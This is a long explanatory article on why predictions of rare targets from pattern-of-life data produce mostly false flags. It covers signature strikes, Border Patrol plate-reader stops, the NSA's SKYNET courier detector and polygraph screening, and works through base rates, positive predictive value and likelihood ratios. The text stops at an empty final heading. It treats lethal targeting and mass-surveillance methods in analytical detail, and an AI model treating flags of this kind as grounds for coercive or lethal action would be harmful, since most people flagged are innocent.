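# Acting on Rare-Event Predictions from Pattern-of-Life Data

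## What pattern-of-life data are and why rare targets are hard to pick out

Pattern-of-life data are records of a person's routine over time, including where they go, whom they contact, when, and by what route. Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and armies gather these records and use them to pick out people they believe to be terrorists, militants or smugglers. Officials may then stop, detain or kill those people. Almost everyone whose records are searched is none of those things, which limits how far anyone can trust the results. If the targets are rare enough, a detector that makes few mistakes per thousand people can still flag mostly innocent people.

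### What the records contain

Most pattern-of-life data are a by-product of ordinary life. Mobile phones transmit their location to the network companies, which also log who called whom. Airlines keep booking records, and roadside cameras read number plates. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study from the research arm of the US National Academies, adds bank and credit card records, purchases, web searches, toll devices in cars, and alarm systems that log when people enter and leave their homes. The study notes that governments can also get much of the data that private companies hold.

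A large share of this is metadata, which is data about a communication or journey (time, place, parties, device) without its content. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, said that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life", a remark that began a well-known exchange, according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. General Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, made metadata sound less revealing when he compared the NSA's phone records to billing statements in a talk covered in CISAC's *Former NSA director defends surveillance programs*.

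The exchange took place at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, during a debate on the NSA and privacy that Jeffery (2014) covered for the student newspaper in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*. David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, put Baker's line to Hayden, who called it "absolutely correct" and added, "We kill people based on metadata. But that's not what we do with this ..." According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), "this metadata" apparently meant the American phone records that the NSA had taken from telephone companies since October 2001. Hayden said these were kept in a "lockbox" and that the agency could not use them to map anyone's social network or patterns of behaviour. His full remark is good evidence that metadata contributed to lethal decisions in other programmes, but it does not show how heavily those decisions relied on metadata or what other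 evidence was used.

### From records to a flag

Analysts first have to decide which records belong to the same person. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to the study above, describes this as surprisingly hard. Names have several spellings, people move and marry, and identity numbers are missing or wrong. A wrong link attributes one person's journeys to another. According to the appendix, even a misdialled call might make the caller a person of interest.

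In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller distinguishes two ways to get a pattern to search for. Analysts can write down in advance what they consider suspicious, or they can train a program on known cases and let it find whatever separates those cases from everyone else. The second method can find patterns no analyst would have thought of, but it can also pick up a feature that the known cases happen to share and that has nothing to do with terrorism. The scarcity of known cases makes this error more likely. Data mining has helped companies spot consumer fraud, but the National Research Council found it less helpful against terrorism because so little is known about which patterns indicate terrorism.

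The program then gives each person a score for how closely their records fit the pattern. According to Grothoff and Porup in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, the NSA programme SKYNET used the phone metadata of 55 million people to try to rate each person's likelihood of being a terrorist. A score above a chosen threshold becomes a flag, which marks a person, phone, vehicle or boat as a suspected target.

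The National Research Council assumed that people would set the threshold for flagging someone according to the resources available, which in practice means the number of cases staff can review. That number has no bearing on how likely a flagged person is to be guilty. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also more innocent people. Müller points out that programs that hunt for something very rare and very dangerous have to avoid misses above all, so their designers accept false alarms from the outset.

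### Three uses of the same records

Sometimes an agency already knows whom it wants and needs to know where he is. Mistakes in this kind of work are mostly about where the target is, when he is there and who is with him. Israel and the United States killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in an air strike on 28 February 2026. For years beforehand, according to The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), Israeli intelligence had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. Algorithms compiled files on senior officials' bodyguards, with their addresses, duty hours, routes to work and the people they usually protected. Identifying Khamenei required no score, but the agencies had to establish whether he would be in his offices that morning, and with whom. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm both points, and the CIA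 also had a human source.

Investigators may instead want to test their suspicion of a named person. They look at the person's calls, money and travel, and at who else appears in those records. The National Research Council calls this subject-based data mining and regards it as standard police work done faster. The suspicion came from another source, perhaps an informant or an arrest, so the suspect is far more likely than a stranger to be a real target before anyone checks the records.

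The remaining use is to search a whole population for unknown people who behave as known targets do. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes how the US Border Patrol does this with cars. The agency's cameras read the plates of millions of drivers. Software uses the readings to build what the agency calls "patterns of life" and flags unusual ones for human inspection. Agents may then ask local police to find a traffic offence and pull the car over. One driver, Alek Schott, had made an overnight trip from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, where he met a colleague before a business meeting. Deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Another, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, was carrying parcels to families in Mexico, along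 with thousands of dollars in cash that his supervisor said came from customers. Police arrested him, but no charges followed. The agency's parent body, Customs and Border Protection, told the reporters that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs the programme.

In a search like this, only the pattern sets the flagged person apart from everybody else on the road, so the rarity of real targets makes flags least reliable here.

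### Signature strikes

A signature strike is the lethal version of a population search. It targets people for their behaviour, without the attackers knowing who they are. Legal scholars contrast it with the "personality" strike, which targets a known individual (UCLA International Institute, 2013, reporting a lecture by Kevin Jon Heller). In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) wrote that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. That may well be right, but the evidence is weak. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found in early 2013 that such estimates relied on unnamed officials and that outsiders could rarely tell which kind of strike an attack had been.

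The first public reference to signature strikes seems to be a February 2008 New York Times report that American operators in Pakistan no longer had to confirm a militant leader's identity before firing. They could strike convoys that looked like those of Al Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* reports that the Bush administration went further that summer, adopting what one official called a "reasonable man" standard. Strikes in Pakistan reached about 120 in 2010. President Obama balked when a CIA official first explained the practice to him, but he let it continue, and in April 2012 he extended it to Yemen under rules that officials described as stricter.

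Zenko dates the practice to the first American targeted killing, in Yemen in November 2002, but this uses the term loosely. An NSA analyst had recognised the voice of the CIA's target, Abu Ali al-Harithi, on a satellite phone in the car. The CIA did not know who was riding with him, and one of the five others who died was a US citizen. The vocabulary has returned with the US strikes on boats accused of carrying drugs, which began in September 2025, according to PBS News. Pentagon briefers spoke of a "target signature", CNN reported, and military officials acknowledged to lawmakers that they did not know the names of the dead.

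Officials have described signatures in very different ways over the years. The descriptions ProPublica collected range from unknown men assembling a car bomb to "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", the definition given by Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan. Assembling a car bomb is close to proof by itself, but Munter's definition would fit millions of people. Many signature strikes also follow long surveillance of a suspicious "pattern of life" rather than a sudden threat, according to Geographical Imaginations (2012). The judgment therefore depends on how distant observers interpret routine behaviour.

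It is hard to say how often those readings were right. After one apparent signature strike in 2011, American officials said that about 20 militants had died, while villagers gave the Associated Press evidence of 38 dead civilians. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters count in which only 8% of some 500 "militants" killed by drones from 2008 to 2010 were top-tier or mid-to-high-level figures. The rest were not necessarily mistakes, since a foot soldier can also be a lawful target. The former Justice Department lawyer Jennifer Daskal told ProPublica that in a traditional war, an army need not know each person's identity if it has reasonable grounds to think that the target belongs to the enemy force, but that this is much harder to determine with a clandestine enemy. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many of the people who fit a signature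 really belong to the enemy force.

### The arithmetic of a rare target

The same question arises in cancer screening, where the data are far better. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook case of mammograms for women over 40, in which 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. The base rate, the share of the screened population that belongs to the class sought, is therefore 1%. The test flags 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, is 90%. It wrongly flags the other 10% of the 990 healthy women (the false positive rate), or 99 women. Every woman falls into one of four groups.

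| | Has cancer | Does not have cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 8 true positives | 99 false positives | 107 |
| Test negative | 2 false negatives (misses) | 891 true negatives | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A woman with a positive result wants to know how many of the 107 positives are right. The answer is 8, or about 7%. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. In general,

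PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

which here gives 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 0.075.

Many people expect a figure nearer 80% because they confuse the share of sick women who test positive with the share of women testing positive who are sick. Von Felten and colleagues note that physicians make this mistake too. Psychologists call the underlying habit base rate neglect. Researchers have proposed using whole numbers of people, as in the table, as one remedy.

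The mammogram is still useful because a positive result raises a woman's chance of having cancer from 1% to over 7%, which is ample reason for another test. But accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of results that are correct, is a nearly useless guide. The test is right for 899 of the 1,000 women, while labeling every woman healthy would be right for about 990.

Now suppose that doctors send 1,000 women for the same test because they have already found something worrying, and that half of these women have cancer. The test flags 400 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are not, so the PPV rises to 89% even though the test itself has not changed. Checking a suspicion about a known person differs from searching a whole population in the same way, and terrorists are much rarer in any general population than breast cancer is among women over 40. Müller remarks that if a system names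 more than 200,000 people as suspected members of terrorist groups, nearly all of them are innocent.

### What may follow a flag

A 7% chance of cancer justifies a second test but not surgery. Likewise, the action taken on a person who has been flagged should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. The actions that may follow a flag fall into three classes.

Officials can stop or undo a reversible action, such as checking another database or watching for longer, with little lasting harm to the person. A bank does something similar when it phones a customer about an odd card payment. Even these steps can raise privacy concerns. The National Research Council pointed out that some concerns arise as soon as a system singles someone out, whether or not a person ever sees the data.

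Coercive action (a stop, search, seizure, arrest or detention) uses state power against someone's will but leaves them alive to contest it. Officials can end the action and sometimes compensate the person, but they cannot give back the time. Gutierrez Lugo's employer estimated that he had spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear his driver and recover the trailer. To contest the action, a person also needs to know what prompted it. In the Texas stops that Tau and Burke describe, officers used traffic offences to hide the tip they had received from federal agents, so drivers had no idea that they had been flagged.

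Lethal action kills the person or is likely to. If the person dies, evidence found later may clear their name but cannot help them in any other way.

Anyone deciding whether a flag justifies one of these actions, such as an overseer, judge, legislator or developer, needs answers to eight questions. The order of the questions matters because error rates, for instance, mean little without the base rate, and nobody can compare a probability with a threshold before checking whether the probability is sound.

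1. How common are real targets in the population that the system screened?
2. What sensitivity and false positive rate does the operator claim, and on which people did it measure them?
3. Where the system states a probability, does that match how often people with the same score turn out to be targets?
4. What other evidence points to this person, and does it come from somewhere independent of the flag?
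5. Did the human reviewer have the time, the information and the authority to reject the flag?
6. How likely must it be that the person is a target before this action is better than doing nothing?
7. Would waiting, or a reversible check, do instead?
8. What record will show afterwards whether the flag was right?

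## How rare the target is and how often a flag is right

Before any search begins, officials decide what counts as a target and whom to screen. Either decision can change the base rate a thousandfold, and the PPV changes with it.

### What counts as a target

A programme that searches phone records for "terrorists" needs a more specific target, such as couriers who carry messages between leaders, members of an armed group, associates of those members, or people who will attack someone this year. A hypothetical country of 55 million people might have 55,000 associates, 5,500 members, 550 couriers and 55 people who will attack this year. The base rate would then be 1 in 1,000 for associates, 1 in 10,000 for members, 1 in 100,000 for couriers and 1 in a million for attackers.

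Suppose a detector flags half of the people analysts want to find, whether those are associates or attackers, and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. If the analysts want associates, they get about 27,500 correct flags and as many false ones, for a PPV of 50%. If they want attackers, they get about 28 correct flags and still about 27,500 false ones, for a PPV of 0.1%. An agency can therefore make its flags look 500 times more reliable by choosing a broader label, without improving the detector.

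The broader label also gives officials less reason to act. An associate may be a cousin, a landlord or the group's mechanic. Even if all 55 attackers are among the 55,000 associates, a correctly flagged associate has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, assuming the detector flags attackers at the same rate as other associates. Because half of the flags are wrong, the chance for any flagged person is 1 in 2,000. An official who hears that the flags are right half the time, and takes this to mean that half of the people flagged are attackers, overestimates the danger a thousandfold.

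The same thing happens in American courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whom to jail before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. Its "high risk" flag for violence was applied to 39.6% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not. Under the dataset's broad definition of violent reoffending, 17.3% of defendants reoffended and 47% of the flags were right. Pretrial decisions usually concern a narrower event, an arrest for a violent felony before trial, which happens with 2–5% of defendants in most places. At a rate of 3%, only 12% of the flags would be right. That figure is a projection, which assumes that the flag's error rates would be the same for the narrower crime.

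Sometimes the broad label is the right one, as in a conventional war, where membership of the enemy force is enough to make someone a lawful target. But if the reason for a strike is that someone is about to attack, a high PPV for "associate" does not show that he is. Investigators can also check whether a man is carrying messages now, but they can only forecast whether he will attack this year, and that forecast can turn out false even if he is planning an attack today.

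### Whom to screen

Everyone belongs to many groups. The same man may be an adult in Pakistan, a resident of a border district, a frequent night-time traveller and the cousin of a militant. Targets make up a different share of each group, and no formula determines which share to use as his base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

In an article on airport screening, writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated the base rate of terrorists among air passengers. They counted 21 terrorists who had boarded US flights in 11 years, raised this to 50 a decade, and divided by a decade of passengers at 2 million a day, which gave 7 in a billion. They then supposed that screeners could spot 99% of terrorists after a few seconds of conversation and would wrongly flag only 1% of other people. Even with such screeners, only about one flag in 1.5 million would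 be right.

That base rate applies to a passenger about whom nothing is known. The same article mentions the man who tried to blow up an airliner in 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. His father had already reported him to the CIA in Nigeria. Attackers must be far more common among passengers whose fathers have reported them to the CIA, but there are too few such passengers to measure how much more common.

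A narrower group usually fits the person better but leaves fewer cases to count. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised an earlier review of the subject for paying too little attention to how the precision of a base rate interacts with the choice of reference class. Levi also pointed out that a probability judgment may be indeterminate, with no single figure to defend. This is a reason to ask an agency for the narrowest group whose size and number of targets it can justify, and for a range where the count is uncertain. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the PPV of the detector described above could be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

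Narrowing the population is also the most effective way to make a flag more likely to be right. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* gives figures for a hypothetical lie detector set to catch 80% of the people who pose a major security risk. If 1 person in 1,000 is a risk, the test implicates 208 innocent people for each real risk. The figure falls to 21 at 1 in 100 and to about 2 at 1 in 10. If half the people tested are risks, the test implicates one innocent person for every five real risks.

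But narrowing the search has drawbacks. If analysts in the imaginary country search only one district of 550,000 people, where half of the 550 couriers live, the base rate rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000, but they cannot find the other half. They also need an outside reason to choose that district, and that reason cannot also count as evidence against the people who live there. Similarly, if they limit the search to people who cross a certain border, crossing it is no longer evidence against any of them, because everyone in the search has crossed it.

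The detector's error rates may change as well. Innocent people in a closely watched district leave more records, including more that look suspicious. Pollanen illustrates this with a model in which 3% of each of two groups are real risks and a rule flags anyone with enough of ten risk markers. Each marker appears in 15% of innocent people in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed one. The rule wrongly flags 1.1% of innocent people in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one, and its PPV falls from 64% to 11%. These figures come from chosen inputs rather than field data, but they show why an agency cannot simply apply error rates measured nationwide to one district.

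### Bayes' theorem in odds form

It is easier to see what the base rate does if we work in odds. Odds compare the number of targets with the number of non-targets, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Write π for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *q* for the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged person is a target:

P(target | flag) = *s* × π ÷ P(flag)

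and the probability that the person is not:

P(non-target | flag) = *q* × (1 − π) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag) is the share of the whole population that the system flags. It appears in both lines, so it cancels when we divide the upper line by the lower one:

P(target | flag) ÷ P(non-target | flag) = (*s* ÷ *q*) × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

The left side is the odds that a flagged person is a target, and the last term is the odds before the flag. The middle term, *s* ÷ *q*, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the system is to flag a target than a non-target. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio.

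For the mammogram, the likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 99, so 8 positives in 107 are right, as in the table of 1,000 women. Concluding that a flag is probably right just because the likelihood ratio is large is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

### How strong a flag has to be

The same equation shows how large the likelihood ratio must be for flags to reach a given PPV. Call the desired PPV α. A PPV of α is the same as odds of α to 1 − α, so the likelihood ratio times the starting odds must come to at least α ÷ (1 − α). Rearranging gives

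likelihood ratio ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

Pollanen calls this bound the likelihood ratio wall. When the base rate is 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. At 3%, it needs a ratio of about 32. Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

Couriers in the imaginary country are much rarer, at 1 in 100,000. If officials want 90% of the flags to be right, α ÷ (1 − α) is 9 and (1 − π) ÷ π is 99,999, so the likelihood ratio has to be almost 900,000. With a sensitivity of 50%, the false positive rate can be no higher than 0.5 ÷ 900,000, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Among 55 million people, that allows about 31 false flags. The system also finds 275 of the 550 couriers, so 275 of its 306 flags, or about 90%, are right.

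| Label | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 90% | False flags allowed among 55 million people, at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 | 3,056 |
| Member | 1 in 10,000 | about 90,000 | 306 |
| Courier | 1 in 100,000 | about 900,000 | 31 |
| Will attack this year | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 9,000,000 | 3 |

Asking for less certainty does not help much. If officials accept flags that are right only half the time, the required likelihood ratio for couriers falls from 900,000 to about 100,000. Rescaling the scores does not help either, because it does not change the likelihood ratio.

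The bound follows from the definitions alone, so it applies to any method, including a neural network, an experienced analyst or an informant. For the same reason, it cannot show that the required ratio is out of reach, and DNA evidence reaches it easily. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) puts the chance that a standard DNA profile matches the wrong person at around 1 in a trillion. If one person in a million left the sample, a match makes the odds about a million to one that the police have the right person, leaving laboratory mistakes aside. Whether travel and phone records can provide evidence nearly this strong is an empirical question, but doing so is difficult because large numbers of innocent people also travel at night, change phones and visit border towns.

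### Why many weak coincidences do not rescue the search

Designers can try to get around this by combining clues, but Pollanen shows that an innocent person is much more likely to match 15 suspicious indicators than intuition suggests. Suppose that a system checks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places, and that an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10³⁵, which is effectively zero. But the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose them, which offsets almost all of the improbability of matching a particular set.

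An innocent person matches five indicators on average (1,000 × 0.005). Pollanen uses the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, to find the chance of matching 15 or more. That chance is 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts per million innocent people (an exact calculation gives about 216). Only ten of every million people in the imaginary country are couriers, so even if the system caught all ten, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

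Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts. If the system required 20 matches instead of 15, the same formula would give about one false alert per 3 million people, or 19 in the whole country, which is within the allowance of 31. In Pollanen's formulas, the PPV approaches 100% as the threshold rises, so Pollanen's claim that no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure beyond a certain scale is too strong. But raising the threshold doesn't work in practice, because the system would also miss more targets and the formula relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for real records.

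The assumption is that indicators are independent among innocent people, so matching one doesn't change the probability of matching another. In real routines, matches are often linked. Someone whose drive to work passes one watched location will probably pass the next one along the road, and will do so again the next day. These links don't change the average number of matches, but they make very high counts much more common.

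An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 1,000 indicators consist of 200 groups of five, and anyone who matches one indicator in a group matches all five. An innocent person still matches five indicators on average, but three coincidences are now enough to reach 15 matches, and four are enough to reach 20. About 80,000 innocent people per million would reach 15 matches, and about 19,000 would reach 20.

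Pollanen estimates that a system that follows people across 10,000 map cells in a city of 100 square kilometres may have only about 64 independent observations of each person, if data from places within roughly 500 metres of each other are correlated. A year of daily records may provide about six independent observations if habits last for about a month. Pollanen describes these estimates as heuristic approximations, not theorems.

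There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect, because agencies keep operational data secret. Pollanen built a mock screening system from US census records on 30,162 people, using 15 attributes such as self-employment, overtime and foreign birth, and treated everyone as innocent. At thresholds of four to seven matches, the system flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the Poisson formula predicted, while at three and eight it flagged slightly fewer. These errors are far smaller than in the extreme case above. But repeated journeys along the same roads are likely to be more closely linked than a person's job and marital status, so the errors could be larger for movement data.

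More data can increase false flags if the threshold stays the same. In one of Pollanen's examples, a border system checks travellers against 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches five or more. At the start, about 0.4% of innocent travellers are flagged by chance. If the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, more than half are flagged after four years.

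### AUC and lift

Developers often report a detector's performance without reporting its PPV. A common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

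The AUC compares targets with non-targets one pair at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. Pollanen's approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70 are a PPV of 70% if half of the people screened are targets, 25% if a tenth are, and 10% if 3% are. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, makes the same criticism of the AUC in forecasts of rare financial events.

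Most flags can be wrong even when the AUC is very high. If each of the 550 couriers scores higher than 99% of innocent people, the AUC is 0.99. But the other 1% of innocent people outrank the couriers, and in a country of 55 million that is about 550,000 people. To catch all the couriers, analysts would have to flag these people too, and about one flag in a thousand would be right.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made this point about the US Department of Energy's use of polygraph (lie detector) tests to look for spies among its laboratory staff. The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which it thought was higher than a real polygraph's would be. It then calculated the results at two thresholds.

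| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Both rows describe the same test with the same AUC. The stricter threshold raises the likelihood ratio from about 5 to about 51, but misses eight of the ten spies. A PPV of 90% would require a ratio of about 9,000. If the scores of spies and loyal staff follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold that achieves this would catch fewer than one spy in 20,000. The committee concluded that, with this test, the department had to choose between too many false accusations and too many missed spies. It advised agencies that kept using polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

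Lift can also make a system look more accurate than it is. It measures how many times more likely a flagged person is to be a target than someone picked at random, so it equals the PPV divided by the base rate. When targets are rare, lift can be very large even if most flags are wrong. A reader called Tom worked through an example in the comments on the security expert Bruce Schneier's 2012 blog post, *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Suppose that 300 million people include 1,000 terrorists, and that a system finds 40% of them while wrongly flagging 1 innocent person in 10,000. A flagged person is then about 4,000 times more likely to be a terrorist than someone picked at random, but only 1.3% of flagged people are terrorists.

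Tom thought the lift was the figure that mattered, because airports already search everyone, and a system that let them search only the riskiest 5% would spare the rest a lot of trouble, even if nearly all of the 5% were innocent. That is a fair argument, and lift is the right measure for deciding where to send a limited number of searchers. But as Tom acknowledged, it doesn't support detaining someone, because the person detained has a 98.7% chance of being innocent, even if a random choice would have been much worse.

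### An old problem

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone searched phone records. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed tests that clinicians used to diagnose patients and predict how they would fare. They proposed that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Most published tests were hard to judge by this standard because, they complained, base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that their colleagues confused sensitivity with PPV.

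Like the mammogram, the stricter polygraph setting fails their test, because it classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, while clearing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. But the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. An agency may reasonably accept 39 false alarms to catch two spies if a false alarm leads only to a discreet background check.

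The defence establishment has known about base rate neglect for decades. The Pentagon's research agency sponsored a study by Bar-Hillel (1977) on the grounds that military decisions depend heavily on intuitive judgments, and that ignoring base rates is one of the more powerful errors in such judgments. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier (2005) applied the argument to the mass surveillance programmes that searched Americans' calls, emails and purchases for signs of a plot after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He assumed a trillion events a year, 10 real plots, and an implausibly good system that missed only 1 plot in 1,000 and raised a false alarm on 1 innocent event in 100. The system would produce a billion false alarms for every plot it found, and about 27 million a day. Even with a false positive rate of one in a million, the police would have about 2,750 false alarms to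 investigate every day.

These numbers are so large partly because Schneier counted events, at about ten per American per day, and treated each one as a separate test. A programme that combined each person's records and scored 300 million people once a year would raise 3 million false alarms at the same 1% rate, or 300,000 for each of the ten plots. That is less than a three-thousandth of his figure, but still far too many to investigate. Defenders of such programmes reply that agencies screen in several stages, so an alarm from the first stage need not lead to an investigation.

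Schneier thought data mining worked against credit card fraud because thieves misuse about 1% of cards each year, they tend to buy the same kinds of goods, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call. But against terrorism, he wanted investigators to decide whom to look into and then use computers to help, as in subject-based data mining.

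## Testing a claimed error rate: the NSA's courier detector

Agencies that search for terrorists rarely publish their error rates. Edward Snowden leaked NSA analysts' account of their tests of SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone metadata. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 slides dated 5 June, gives a false positive rate of 0.008%, or 8 in 100,000. The slides contain enough detail to check where that figure came from and how far to trust it.

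### How the analysts tested their detector

The analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. They started with seven phones that they believed couriers had used, and asked whether they could find others that "behave similarly". They did this by comparing 80 features of each phone's use, such as how many calls it received a day and how many cell towers it connected to, rather than by tracing calls outwards from the known phones. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

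The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known courier phones and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. In early trials its equal error rate, the level at which misses and false alarms are equally common, was between 10% and 20%. Results became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest allies, because these phones were harder to tell from the couriers' phones. To catch half of the couriers, the detector had to flag 20% of the other phones, or 43% if it used only outgoing activity, compared with 50% for guessing.

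The analysts then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a week, and the next, depending on the answer, might be whether it received more than five calls a day. The computer selects the questions that best separate courier phones from other phones in the training data. A single tree easily fits chance patterns in those data, so the computer builds hundreds, each from a different random sample of phones, and considers only a random selection of features for each question. A phone's score is, roughly, the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

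The analysts tested the forest on each of the seven courier phones in turn. They trained it on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, then checked how highly it scored the one left out. This procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, is a sensible way to use scarce examples. The analysts used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. This assumption is reasonable because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about two of them.

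At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones. To get more training examples, the analysts searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these phones to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

The extra phones were weaker examples than the original seven. A report that contains the word "courier" may also list the number of the courier's brother, or of a shopkeeper he rang. The analysts also kept only the phones that travelled in interesting ways, which trained the forest on their own idea of suspicious travel. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, warn of a similar problem with watch lists, which are a tempting source of training data when confirmed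 terrorists are few. An algorithm trained on a list full of wrongly suspected people will flag more people like them.

It is also unclear whether the analysts counted the extra phones among the couriers the forest had to find. If they did, the test became easier, because they had picked those phones partly for the behaviour the forest measured.

### From a rate to a number of phones

Even a rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400 false flags across 55 million phones. The table shows the number of false flags at each of the two rates, and the PPV if the detector caught half of the couriers.

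| False positive rate | False flags among 55 million phones | PPV if there are 100 couriers | PPV if there are 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

The true number of couriers is unknown, but even at the lower false-positive rate, Al Qaeda's leaders would have to have had 8,800 of them in Pakistan for half of the flags to be right. The likelihood ratio at that rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.00008, or 6,250, which is very high for behavioural data. If there were 100 couriers, the ratio would have to be about 5 million for 90% of the flags to be right.

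The result is still impressive as a way of finding leads. If the figures are sound, the forest cut 55 million phones to fewer than 5,000 and kept half of the couriers. An agency could look more closely at 5,000 phones, as long as nobody assumed that they all belonged to couriers.

### What eight false alarms can show

The 0.008% rate comes from about eight false alarms in a sample of 100,000 phones. Another random sample might have produced five or twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 false alarms per 100,000 phones. A true rate below that range would rarely produce as many as eight false alarms in a sample this size, and a rate above it would rarely produce so few. Across 55 million phones, the interval corresponds to between 1,900 and 8,700 false flags.

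The earlier rate of 0.18%, or about 180 false alarms, gives an interval of 85,000 to 115,000, which is much narrower in proportion because there were more errors to count. A test of a given size finds fewer errors in a better detector, so it measures the error rate with less relative precision.

In the extreme case, a test produces no errors. If a detector has a false positive rate of *p* and testers run it on *n* innocent phones, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* trials produce no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

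If the NSA's forest had raised no false alarms among the 100,000 phones, its true false-alarm rate could therefore have been 3 in 100,000, or 1,650 false flags across Pakistan. If there were 100 couriers and the forest flagged half of them, the PPV could still have been as low as 3%. To show that at least half the flags were right, the analysts would have needed to see no false alarms among 3.3 million phones. But a random sample of that size would probably include about six real couriers, so they could no longer assume that every phone in it belonged to an innocent person.

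### What seven couriers can show

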